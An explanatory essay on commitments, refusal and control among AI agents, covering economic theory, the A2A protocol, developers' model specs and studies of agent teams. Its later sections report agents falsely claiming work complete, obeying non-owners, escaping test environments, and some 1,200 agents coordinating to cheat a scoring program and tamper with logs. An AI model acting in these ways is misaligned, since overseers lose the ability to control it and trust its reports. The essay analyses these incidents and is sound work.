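A joint persistent goal consists of beliefs and goals, which outsiders cannot inspect. Researchers who study social commitments start instead from the commitments the parties have made to each other. *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems* requires that commitments be evaluated "in the world, not in the mind of any agent", unless a commitment is about a mental state.

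In a social commitment, a debtor commits to a creditor to bring about a result if a condition holds. For instance, the carrier commits to the manufacturer to collect the parts on Thursday if the manufacturer confirms the booking by Tuesday noon. Under the life cycle in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, the commitment ends without violation if the carrier cancels before the manufacturer confirms, but the carrier violates it by cancelling afterwards. The manufacturer can release the carrier before or after confirming, and the commitment expires if Tuesday noon passes without a confirmation.

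Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, also lists delegation, in which a new debtor replaces the old one. In his version, the original debtor remains ultimately responsible. A carrier that passes the load to a subcontractor is therefore still accountable to the manufacturer if no truck arrives.

These definitions alone do not require a warning. A carrier that sends no truck violates its commitment in the same way whether it says nothing or calls on Wednesday, although the call would give the manufacturer a day to find someone else. *Commitments and Conventions* (Jennings, 1993) addresses this by adding conventions, which are means of monitoring commitments as circumstances change. "Report at once if you cannot keep a commitment" is such a convention, and the parties can include it in their common policy.

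Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, observe that agents built on language models typically have no explicit mechanism for commitments, so others can only infer their intentions from behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent that has to make an appointment with one person finds that person unavailable and books a meeting with someone else. They support their view with argument rather than measurements. The argument still favours social commitments over joint intentions for such agents, because ordinary software can record who owes what to whom without access to the model's reasoning.

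### Separate interests and the right to walk away

Commitments tell the parties what they owe each other once they have agreed. They do not ensure that the parties agree whenever it would be worthwhile. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no procedure can ensure this in general. They made the following assumptions:

- One seller and one buyer can trade one indivisible item, such as the carriage of one load.
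- The seller alone knows its cost and the buyer alone knows its value. Each regards the other's figure as a random draw, independent of its own, from a known range in which every figure is possible.
- The two ranges overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Both parties care only about their own gain in money and are neutral towards risk.

Under these assumptions, no procedure has all four of these properties: the parties trade exactly when the value exceeds the cost, each does best by acting on its true figure, nobody outside adds money, and each party, knowing its own figure, does not expect to lose by taking part. "Procedure" covers haggling, sealed bids and any protocol between software agents. The last property, called the participation constraint, expresses the right to refuse in economic terms. This version of the right is fairly weak, since a party can refuse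 only once, before the procedure begins. The impossibility also holds if a party can walk away after learning the price, because that right is stronger.

Suppose the carrier's cost and the manufacturer's value both lie between $0 and $1,000, with every figure equally likely. Trade is then worthwhile half the time and would bring an average gain of $167 per load, counting loads that aren't shipped as zero. But a carrier with a cost of $300 has a reason to claim $450, and a manufacturer has a reason to understate its value. Even with the best possible procedure, the parties trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least $250, which happens 28% of the time. The average gain falls to $141, so about a sixth of the possible gain is lost.

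The reason lies in how payments produce honesty. Groves studied a conglomerate whose managers might send false reports to the head, and found payments that lead them to tell the truth and act as a team. Each party should receive the whole gain that its participation creates. In the freight case, the manufacturer pays the carrier's reported cost and the carrier receives the manufacturer's reported value, so neither can profit from a false report. But the manufacturer then pays less than the carrier receives, and the shortfall equals the full gain from the trade, or $167 on average.

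The two firms could cover this with a fixed fee of about $83 each. If they had to decide before learning their figures, both would pay, because each would expect to gain $167. But a carrier that knows its cost is $900 expects to gain only $5, which is less than the fee, so it will decline. Every carrier with a cost above about $592 would do the same, and the fees would no longer cover the payments. The loss comes from allowing firms to refuse after they learn their own figures.

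The theorem does not apply if the carrier's cost is always below $400 and the manufacturer's value is always above $500, because a fixed price of $450 then works perfectly. The loss also shrinks quickly when there are many carriers and shippers, because no single firm's exaggeration moves the price much. Even where the theorem applies, it implies only that some of the gain is lost, and in the example the firms keep most of the gain.

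### What payments, contracts and repeated dealings repair

A payment can restore the best outcome in the earlier example, where only the receiver has private information. With a share of 0.2, the owner loses 1 by accepting a job while its machine is idle and 4 by accepting one while it is busy. If the sender adds any payment between 1 and 4 for each accepted job, the owner accepts exactly when the machine is idle, and the average shared value returns to 6. Nobody has to check whether a refusal was honest. With a payment above 4, the owner would also take jobs when the machine is busy. To choose the payment, the sender needs to know roughly how much the owner loses by accepting, and if those losses are also private, the payment may fall outside that range.

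A contract can reach the same result with a penalty. If the owner has to pay 2 for every refusal, it accepts jobs when idle, losing 1 instead of 2, and refuses them when busy, losing 2 instead of 4. This costs the owner an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 per request, so it will sign only for a retainer of at least that much. Contracts also help with Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem if the firms sign before they know their figures for any particular load. A carrier and a manufacturer that agree in January on a procedure for the year can make every worthwhile trade, but they have to give up the right to refuse the procedure for individual loads.

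Repeated dealings can enforce cooperation without a court. Suppose two firms each send the other one job a month. A firm gains 8 from each of its jobs that the other accepts and loses 1 on each job it accepts while its own machine is idle. If each machine is idle 60% of the time, each firm gains an average of 0.6 × 8 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.2 a month. Turning down an idle-time job saves 1 but may end the arrangement. Even if the arrangement had only a one-in-four chance of continuing each month, the expected future gains would be 1.4, which is more than the 1 saved by refusing.

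This works only if a firm can recognise a dishonest refusal. An honest firm also refuses 40% of the time, so ending the arrangement after one refusal would soon destroy it. The firms could instead limit the number of refusals over many requests. If its busy spells are independent, an honest firm would refuse more than 55 out of 100 requests only about once in a thousand times. A firm close to the limit has reason to save its remaining refusals for busy periods, when each is worth 4 to it instead of 1. The limit works less well for carriers that are all busy in the same weeks, because an honest carrier can then exceed it through bad luck. The threat of lost business also weakens when both firms know the arrangement is about to end.

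## May an AI agent refuse another agent's request?

A firm in the repeated-dealings example refuses a job when accepting it would cost too much. An AI agent can also refuse for reasons its owner did not choose, because the company that trained its model is usually not the owner. Whether a refusal shows autonomy in Enslow's sense therefore depends on whether it comes from the owner's choices or the model's training.

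### Where a refusal comes from

The carrier's agent might decline a load from the manufacturer's agent for several reasons. It may have no truck left on Thursday. Its owner may have told it to take nothing under $600. It may lack permission to collect from a customs warehouse. Or the manufacturer's agent may have asked it to leave a hazardous chemical off the shipping papers, and its model's developer may have trained the model not to help with that.

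These refusals differ in who can change them.

| Source of the refusal | Who can change it | Autonomy in Enslow's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capacity | The owner, by adding capacity | Yes, if the agent weighs the request against its own load |
| Owner's instructions | The owner, at any time | Yes |
| Missing authorisation | Whoever issues the permission | Only if the agent's own side issues it |
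| Trained rules | The model's developer | Hardly |

A refusal based on the $600 minimum is the clearest case of autonomy. The carrier sets the minimum, and its agent applies it while the two firms continue to work together. The autonomy belongs to the agent and its owner jointly, because the owner can withdraw the instruction at any time.

When an agent refuses because a permission is missing, the customs warehouse has in effect made the decision and the agent only passes it on. Trained rules are even further from local control, because the owner can adjust some of a model's defaults where the developer allows it, or switch to another developer's model, but cannot rewrite the rules. If both firms' agents run on the same model, they share a set of rules that neither firm wrote. That looks more like a small degree of unity of control than like autonomy, although the rules do not cover most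 of what a carrier does.

The manufacturer's agent should respond differently in each case. It can wait for a truck, offer $600, or look for someone who can grant the permission. It should not keep rewording the request about the shipping papers to get the model to agree. The agent therefore needs to know the reason for the refusal, and whether it can find out depends partly on the protocol the agents use.

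### A request in the Agent2Agent protocol

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a protocol for handing work to an agent whose tools, memory and model the sender cannot inspect. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), Google published the protocol in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation, and more than 150 organisations now support it. Version 1.0.0 appeared in March 2026 and version 1.0.1 in May, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an article from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents.

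The manufacturer's agent begins by reading the carrier's agent card, a public file that describes what the agent can do and how to log in. It then sends a message asking the carrier to collect and deliver the parts. The carrier's agent can answer with a plain message, or it can create a task with its own identifier. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol, lists nine states for a task, one of which only marks an unknown state. The other eight could look like this for the shipment:

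| State | Freight example | Can the task continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The carrier's agent acknowledges the request | Yes |
| Working | It looks for a truck and sends it | Yes |
| Input required | It asks how much the load weighs | Yes, after an answer |
| Authorisation required | It needs approval to enter the warehouse | Yes, after approval |
| Completed | The parts have arrived | No |
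| Failed | The carrier's booking system crashes | No |
| Cancelled | The manufacturer no longer needs the delivery | No |
| Rejected | The carrier's agent decides against the job | No |

Refusal is thus a normal outcome with its own state. An agent may reject a task when the request arrives, or later, once it has determined that it "can't or won't proceed". This wording covers both inability and unwillingness.

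A late rejection resembles execution autonomy in databases, where a local system could do nearly all of its work and then abort. None of the eight states commits the agent to finishing. "Submitted" means only that the agent has acknowledged the request, and an agent that is working may still drop the job. A2A alone therefore could not guarantee that the traveller to Lisbon would get both bookings or neither, and the firms would need a separate agreement on holds or cancellations.

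The agent can give a reason in an optional message attached to the task's status. The message can contain text, a file or structured data, but the protocol has no field for a reason and no list of standard reasons. "No truck until Friday" and "we do not carry this product" both arrive as free text under the same state, so the manufacturer's agent has to interpret them.

The protocol has no dedicated field for a counter-offer either. If the carrier's agent rejects the task and mentions Friday in its message, the manufacturer's agent cannot accept within that task, because sending a message to a finished task produces an error. It has to open a new task, which can refer to the old one. The carrier's agent would do better to choose "input required" and ask whether Friday would suit, or Thursday for $80 more. The task then stays open while the two agents bargain. The state doesn't show that the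 question is an offer or how long it stands, so both agents must infer this from the text. They could also agree on an extension that adds their own structured fields to the messages.

Some refusals happen before a task exists. pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), the documentation for the protocol's Go-language library, lists separate errors for a caller that has not proved its identity, a caller without permission and an operation that the agent does not support. A program can therefore often tell missing authorisation from unwillingness without interpreting any text. Each error can also include an explanation and further details.

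In practice the distinction can get lost. Corti, a vendor whose agents use A2A, says in its documentation that it uses "rejected" only when a user has run out of credits or has configured the agent wrongly, so there it means something close to a lack of capacity or a setup error. On one of its two connections, Corti also reports both "rejected" and "authorisation required" as "failed", with a descriptive message. A requester that reads only the state cannot tell whether the agent refused, is waiting for permission or broke down. This looks like a departure from the A2A specification, which, as Ghumare describes it, requires an agent's different connections to be functionally equivalent.

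An agent can also be vague on purpose. Ghumare advises that it give the same answer whether a task does not exist or the caller is not allowed to see it. Otherwise, a stranger could find out which tasks exist by trying identifiers. A competitor could learn about a carrier's shipments this way, for example.

### What the protocol leaves to the owners

A2A standardises how agents make and decline requests, but the agents' owners decide when declining is appropriate. The specification requires an agent to check the caller's authority for every operation, including cancellation, but each agent's own authorisation model sets the limits, as AGNTCY points out. Under an earlier guide from the A2A project, authorisation likewise depends on the agent's implementation, the data it handles and the enterprise's policies. In Enslow's terms, the protocol provides loose logical coupling but almost none of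 the common policy.

An agent that reaches the limit of its authority can pause the task and ask for approval instead of refusing. Suppose the carrier's agent needs approval to collect from the warehouse. It moves the task to "authorisation required" and explains what is missing. The manufacturer's agent can supply the approval, negotiate, refuse, or, if it is working for another agent, pass the question up. If it passes the question up, its own task also pauses, and the request can travel up the chain until it reaches a person.

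The pause grants no permission by itself. A credential that the carrier's agent receives during one pause does not automatically cover later messages on the same task. The protocol does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how someone can revoke it, and AGNTCY notes that no standard ties a credential to one task. An approval for the machine parts might therefore also work for other goods in the warehouse, unless the firms or the issuer of the credential have ruled this out.

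A more basic gap is that an A2A message has no field for the operation the sender wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from free-form content. The language model interprets the request before any rule about permitted operations can apply, and a misreading can make the agent wrongly refuse or accept it. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the operation. The declaration may only narrow what the sender is allowed to do, because otherwise any caller could bypass the receiver's rules by declaring the operation it wanted. If the manufacturer's agent declares a request for a price but its text asks for a truck, the carrier's agent should reject the message or ask for authorisation.

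AGNTCY's software already enforces a simpler kind of rule. An administrator lists the tools an agent may call, allows or denies each, and can require a person's approval. The software checks these rules on each call, so a changed rule can take effect on the next one. Such rules make refusals predictable because they don't depend on how the model interprets a message. But they apply to a tool regardless of what it is used for, so an agent allowed to book trucks could book them for a bad purpose.

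### Whose instructions carry authority?

An agent's model has to decide which of the texts in front of it are instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) settles this for the company's models with a chain of command that ranks conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models and from users each have a level of authority. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, but a developer or user can delegate authority to them. The first version of the rules, which thezvi quotes with approval in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already required models to treat instructions in such material "as information rather than instructions".

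A message from another firm's agent normally reaches the model as tool output or quoted text. The carrier's model then receives "Collect on Thursday" as information about what the manufacturer wants, and the logical coupling is loose because the model acts on the message only under the carrier's instruction to serve customers' requests.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. Anthropic calls those whose instructions count for Claude "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. Whether something is a principal depends on its role, not on whether it is a person or a program, so another AI agent can be one. An orchestrator that starts several copies of Claude acts as their operator or user, while the results they send back count as information,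 not instructions. The agent on the other side of a negotiation is not a principal, but Claude should still be honest and considerate towards it.

The same model can therefore be coupled loosely to one agent and much more tightly to another. If the carrier's orchestrator tells a worker agent to compare three routes, the worker should normally do it. If the manufacturer's agent makes the same request, the worker has no duty to comply unless the carrier's instructions cover it. Even the orchestrator has no authority to order the worker to break the developer's rules.

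An agent should decline, or at least wait, when it cannot confirm an approval relayed by an agent that lacked the authority to give it. Suppose another agent tells a worker that the manager has approved a $40,000 payment. If that agent could not have approved the payment itself, the constitution asks Claude to treat the message as a report of an approval and to check it against other information when much is at stake. This is consistent with A2A, in which pausing for authorisation does not grant any authority.

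### Declining a task and resisting a stop order

The developers' rules distinguish refusing a task from refusing an order to stop. Under the constitution, Claude may openly decline a task that it considers wrong, even when the order comes from a principal. But it should not use deception, sabotage or escape to keep its legitimate principals from stopping or correcting it. If they tell it to stop, it should do so and may say that it disagrees. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from pursuing self-preservation or shutdown avoidance as a goal of its own.

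For example, if the carrier tells its agent to leave the hazardous chemical off the shipping papers, the agent can decline, and the carrier can then give the work to someone else. If the carrier instead tells the agent to stop booking loads, the agent can point out that two trucks are already on the road and that their drivers will need instructions, but then it has to stop. Declining to falsify the papers only withholds the agent's own help, whereas continuing to book loads would take a decision away from the carrier.

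The manufacturer has no such power over the carrier's agent. It can ask to cancel its own shipment, but the carrier's agent must first check that the caller is authorized to cancel it. If the manufacturer ordered the carrier's agent to stop serving other customers, the agent should treat the order as a request and refuse it.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can still do damage, as the half-booked trip to Lisbon showed. This is a reason for designers to give agents safe stopping points and for owners to keep someone available to finish the work. If an agent could overrule an order to stop whenever it judged stopping harmful, the order would fail exactly when the agent's judgement was the problem.

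### Do agents refuse strangers?

These texts state how developers want agents to behave, but agents do not always behave that way. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents in a live laboratory environment. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory, and access to files and the chat service Discord, and they could run commands on a computer. The researchers made some harmless requests and also tried to make the agents misbehave.

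The study describes eleven cases. In some, agents disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions on their systems, or obeyed people who neither owned them nor had authority to direct them. The researchers also found that impostors could exploit weak identity checks and that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that a task was complete when the state of the computer was inconsistent with that report.

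This is good evidence that agents with realistic tools sometimes fail to refuse when they should, but it does not show how often. The researchers were specialists looking for weaknesses, and they chose the cases as representative examples. They also describe some failed attempts, but a rate cannot be calculated from eleven cases chosen this way. They tested whole agents, so a failure may have come from the model, the owner's instructions or software that did not check who was asking.

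To measure an error rate, testers would send many agents the same set of requests, some from the owner and some from strangers, and count both the improper requests they obeyed and the proper ones they refused. Both counts are needed because an agent that refused every request would make no errors on the improper ones but would be useless. The sample would also have to be large. An agent that refuses all 100 improper requests in a test may still have a failure rate of about 3%, since an agent with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a carrier whose agent receives a thousand improper requests a year could expect about thirty failures.

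The false reports of completion matter for refusal too, because when an agent says it has finished work it never did, the requester does not look for another agent.

### Safeguard or source of unpredictability?

The best argument for letting component agents refuse requests is that a bad order can spread quickly if they don't. Agents often turn one request into several more, so a single forged message could pass through an orchestrator to every worker below it. A central filter would have to recognise the message at the start, while an agent further down may have information that exposes the error, such as a record that the warehouse has already released the goods. The constitution makes the related argument that a group of agents is only as trustworthy as its members' willingness to check one another.

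Suppose a forged order has to pass three agents in a row, each with a 60% chance of recognising and refusing it. If their mistakes are independent, the order gets through 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. But if all three run on the same model and receive the same wording, they may all make the same mistake, and the order could get through close to 40% of the time. An owner who wants the added protection needs agents that differ in their models, instructions or the information they can check.

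Refusal also cannot prevent harm that no agent requested. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents with a legitimate objective broke out of their test environment and reached another company's systems. The agents chose this harmful method themselves, so there was no harmful request for another agent to refuse.

The opposing view is that a component is hard to build with if nobody can predict its refusals. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, and a small change in wording can alter the result. If the developer updates the model, the agent may decline work that it accepted the week before, even though its owner made no such decision. Small error rates also add up. If a job has 20 steps and an agent mistakenly refuses each with a probability of 1%, the job runs without a refusal only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). These objections do not apply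 to refusals based on a full truck or a $600 minimum, because the owner knows the facts and rules behind them.

Asking again is the obvious response to an unpredictable refusal, but it weakens the safeguard. If an agent refuses a harmful request nine times out of ten, the probability that it will accept at least once in ten independent attempts is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An orchestrator that automatically retries every refusal would therefore remove much of the protection, even if its owner meant no harm. This makes unpredictable refusal a problem for people who want a safeguard as well as for people who want reliable service.

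The weight each argument deserves depends on the cost of a mistake. If wrongly refusing a load means spending $50 to find another carrier, and wrongly releasing goods costs $50,000, the agent should decline or ask a person as soon as the chance that the request is improper exceeds about 0.1%. For a price quote, where an error costs a few dollars either way, the same caution would just slow down the work. Owners can use ordinary software to enforce the limits they know in advance and have the model judge only the requests those limits don't cover.

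They also have to make refusals carry over from one task to the next. An A2A client cannot reopen a rejected task, but it can send the same request in a new one. Unless the receiving agent keeps a record of what it has declined and why, it will consider the request as if it were new each time.

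## How do teams of AI agents perform under central and distributed control?

Enslow and Saponas had not yet evaluated their models of control in 1981, and Sharp's simulations did not include a central scheduler. Researchers have since compared central and distributed control in teams of AI agents. In the broadest comparison, the kind of task affected performance much more than whether an orchestrator controlled the team, and a single agent often did as well as a team.

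### One agent, an orchestrator or a debate

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, arranged agents in five ways:

- A single agent works alone for up to ten steps.
- Three independent agents each attempt the task, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
- An orchestrator divides the task among three agents, then checks and combines their results, for up to five rounds.
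- Three agents debate as equals for three rounds to reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also exchange messages with one another.

The experiments covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so a team of three could not score higher just by doing three times as much reasoning. The table gives average success rates for five of the sets.

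| Tasks | One agent | Orchestrator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Office work with 16 software tools | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

The orchestrated and debating teams are within five percentage points of each other in every row. Orchestrated teams differ much more from single agents, ranging from 28 points higher in finance to 29 points lower in Minecraft. Whether to divide a task therefore mattered more than who divided it. On the sixth set, which was command-line work, the orchestrated teams solved 28% and the single agents 34%.

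Financial analysis suits a team of agents because its parts are largely independent. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' filings and a third estimates the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent has to do these tasks in sequence and tends to run out of steps before it finishes.

Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes only three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took a single look-up and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the team's messages used up budget that it needed for reasoning.

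Teams also had less to gain when a single agent already did well. Once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tended to make results worse, and this pattern held under Kim and colleagues' strictest statistical checks. Exceptions included the debating teams' small gain on the office tasks. If the pattern holds, teams of newer models will be useful less often on the same tasks, because a single agent will be able to solve more of them.

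Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict which arrangement will do best. It was right for 87% of the configurations they held back for testing. For three newer models, however, it always predicted the hybrid, which was never the best. Each success rate for software and command-line tasks comes from only 20 tasks per model and arrangement, so it could be off by about 20 points in either direction.

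### How errors spread and what checking costs

An independent agent's mistake goes straight into the final result because nobody compares the agents' answers. An orchestrator can catch a mistake before combining the answers, and debating agents can challenge it. Kim and colleagues found that independent agents overlooked earlier information at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 11.2% for debating agents and 8.3% for agents under an orchestrator.

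They also report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, debating agents by 7.8 and orchestrated agents by 4.4. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of the increase in wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the factor is only about 1.1 to 1.3. In one set of averages, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks and independent agents failed 63.0%, a factor of about 1.2. The larger factors also did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues had controlled for efficiency and the other measures of coordination.

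Checking takes extra turns of reasoning. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a debating team 26.1 and an orchestrated team 27.7. Because the total budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) was fixed, the teams had fewer tokens for each turn. The single agent solved about three times as many tasks per token as either kind of team.

Hybrid teams, which had both an orchestrator and messages between workers, needed 44.3 turns but did no better overall than orchestrated teams. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% under an orchestrator alone and 3.2% in debates.

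On the web tasks, Kim and colleagues tested teams that combined a strong and a weak model from the same company. Teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did slightly better than the reverse for all three companies, by 42% to 37% for Anthropic's models, 23% to 18% for Google's and 21% to 19% for OpenAI's. These differences are small for a set of 100 tasks, but they do not support the idea that a strong orchestrator can make up for weak workers.

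### Assigning tasks or letting agents claim them

The debating agents worked towards one shared answer, so they did not have to decide who would do what. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied that decision in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. They gave teams of one to five agents twenty small programming tasks, each requiring one function. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

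In the first experiment, a program assigned every task before the team started. In the second, the agents claimed tasks themselves and coordinated by message. Mieczkowski and colleagues call the first arrangement centralised, although no agent acted as orchestrator.

They compared the teams with Amdahl's law, a formula from 1967 for the most that extra processors can speed up a job. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, n agents can be faster than one by at most

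S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

With five agents, this limit is 3.6 if 90% of the work can run in parallel, 1.7 if half can, and 1.2 if only 20% can. The formula ignores the time agents spend exchanging messages, so a real team should do worse. The teams with assigned tasks gained most on the highly parallel work and almost nothing on the work that had to be done in sequence, as the law predicts.

Across all runs, the median speed-up was 1.36 with assigned tasks and 0.88 with claimed tasks, so a typical team that divided its own work took longer than one agent. It also failed more tests, with a median of 19 per run against 4.

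Many of these faults came from agents interfering with each other. Some overwrote a teammate's file, and others started a function before its prerequisites were ready. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting task in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Under the contract net protocol, all three could have bid, but the manager would have awarded the task to only one.

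Agents that divide their own work also have more to discuss. Five agents can form ten pairs, while a coordinator needs only five links to reach them all. Teams whose agents claimed their own tasks sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent talked but finished nothing. In one run, an agent with nothing to do kept offering help and congratulating its teammate, and 45% of the replies did not advance the work.

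Claiming had one clear advantage. If an agent was slow, its teammates could take over tasks it had not started, whereas a team with fixed assignments had to wait. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds with assigned tasks and 1.42 seconds with claimed ones. Both gaps are short, but the advantage would matter more in jobs where one agent can be stuck for an hour.

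The first experiment was close to a best case for central control, because the assigning program had a complete list of the dependencies between tasks and gave each sequential chain to a single agent. An orchestrator on a real project usually has to discover the dependencies during the work. But the comparison favours claiming in one respect, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that timed out and excluded those that kept failing, and only teams that claimed their own tasks needed repeats.

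The agents that claimed tasks had no rule for deciding between rival claims, although software blocked a claim if a prerequisite was unfinished and refused an edit while another agent had the file locked. A rule such as "the lowest-numbered agent keeps a disputed task" would have resolved the triple claim without an orchestrator. Enslow and Saponas had common policies of this kind in mind, so the experiment mainly compares a good plan with the lack of one and is not strong evidence against decentralised control.

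### When agents do not keep their promises

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two agents can rely on each other. Each agent in a pair had to add a different feature to the same open-source program. The agents worked on separate copies of the code and could exchange messages, but neither could see the other's copy. A script then merged the copies and ran tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

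The benchmark has 652 such tasks. With GPT-5, single agents completed 315 of them (48%) and pairs completed 183 (28%). With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 307 and 168, and three weaker models also did worse in pairs. The study measures how much performance drops when two equal agents have to coordinate. It did not test teams with an orchestrator, so it doesn't show whether putting a third agent in charge would have reduced that drop.

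The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, yet pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded about 28% of the time whether or not they could send any. Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines. When an agent stated its plan at the start, 29% of attempts ended in conflicting edits, compared with 52% otherwise. But two agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write incompatible code because they had not discussed what values the code should use.

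The instructions may have contributed to this, because they emphasized preventing merge conflicts and exchanging exact line numbers much more than agreeing on a design. But Khatua and colleagues had revised the instructions several times in response to earlier failures, and found that better wording helped only marginally.

The researchers read 50 failed attempts closely to find out why pairs failed. In 42% of them, an agent carried on as if its partner had never announced a plan. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment, and in 26% the agents communicated poorly, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. These shares are rough because the sample is small. Even if it was random, broken commitments could account for anywhere from about 20% to 45% of all failures.

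In one of these attempts, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing after the merge. The missing code alone does not show whether the agent had lost track of its promise or had tried an edit that failed. Either way, its partner had relied on the promise and could not inspect the first agent's copy.

Larger teams did worse. On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of the decline may come from the number of features rather than from coordination, because each added agent presumably brought another feature that had to work. If each feature had the same independent chance of working, the two-agent rate would imply success rates of about 57% (0.686^1.5) for three agents and 47% (0.686²) for four. The actual rates were well below these, so coordination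 problems probably explain much of the remaining decline.

In the pairs that coordinated well, either both agents confirmed who would do what, or one offered two fully specified options and the other chose. Khatua and colleagues recommend making promises easy to check, for example by having an agent include in its message the exact definition of the function it has written.

*AECP* (2026) builds such checks into a protocol for coding agents, which compares each agent's code with the commitments on record. Outsiders can verify these commitments, as they can the social commitments between the manufacturer and the carrier. The check can reveal that promised code is missing before another agent relies on it, but it does not make an agent keep its promise.

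### Could the agents refuse?

In all three experiments, one group of researchers set up every agent and wrote its instructions. The agents therefore had one owner for the purposes of the test, even if different companies had trained the models.

| Study | Comparison | Could an agent refuse? | Separate owners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One agent, independent agents, orchestrator, debate, hybrid | The study describes no option to decline work; debaters could dispute an answer | No |
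| Mieczkowski and colleagues | Tasks assigned in advance or claimed | Not in the first experiment; in the second, an agent could leave a task unclaimed | No |
| Khatua and colleagues | One agent or two equals | An agent could reject its partner's proposals, but had to deliver its feature | No |

Leaving a task unclaimed is a weak form of refusal, resembling not bidding in the contract net. But the agents had little reason to refuse anything, because they were instructed to complete all twenty tasks between them and none had other work or costs of its own. The researchers did not measure what happened when an agent refused a task.

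Every arrangement thus had unity of control, including those the researchers call decentralised. The arrangements differed in where the agents made decisions. The experiments provide a good deal of evidence about that choice and very little about component autonomy.

The coordination problems probably carry over to agents that belong to different firms and may refuse requests. They still have to divide work and interpret messages, and they also have to deal with refusals and conflicting interests. The benefits of an orchestrator are less certain to carry over, because it needs access to the workers' results to check them. A manufacturer's agent, for example, can't check a carrier's internal records to confirm that a truck is on its way.

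It is also unclear whether a right to refuse would have helped or hurt these teams. Refusing the pointless inventory check in Minecraft would have saved the team some of its budget, but an agent that wrongly refused part of a financial analysis would have left a gap in the report.

Researchers could test this directly by reusing the same tasks but giving some agents a hidden workload. Half the teams would have to accept every assignment, and the other half could decline assignments under a common rule. The researchers would count completed tasks, delays and mistaken refusals. They could then repeat the test with agents that pay a private cost for each task, as the owners of separate agents do.

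### One owner and 1,200 agents

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives strong reason to doubt the experiments' assumption that agents with one owner follow the owner's rules. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

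OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept the results, and tried to tamper with logs.

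noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's report, puts the traffic on the board at more than 70,000 messages and the number of agents that joined the attack at 700. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

These agents cooperated far better than the pairs in CooperBench. The task may partly explain the difference. When many agents search for a flaw, one success is enough and the rest can copy it, whereas a merged program fails if either half is wrong. Much of the activity also came from an unreleased model that was probably more capable than the models in the experiments.

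OpenAI owned all the agents, but they were not under common control in Enslow's sense. OpenAI had a policy that the agents should work in isolation, and hundreds of them broke it. OpenAI also did not apply the same policies to all its agents, since the models in the test ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the safeguards in its products would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, part of the problem was that OpenAI had not applied its own protections to all its agents.

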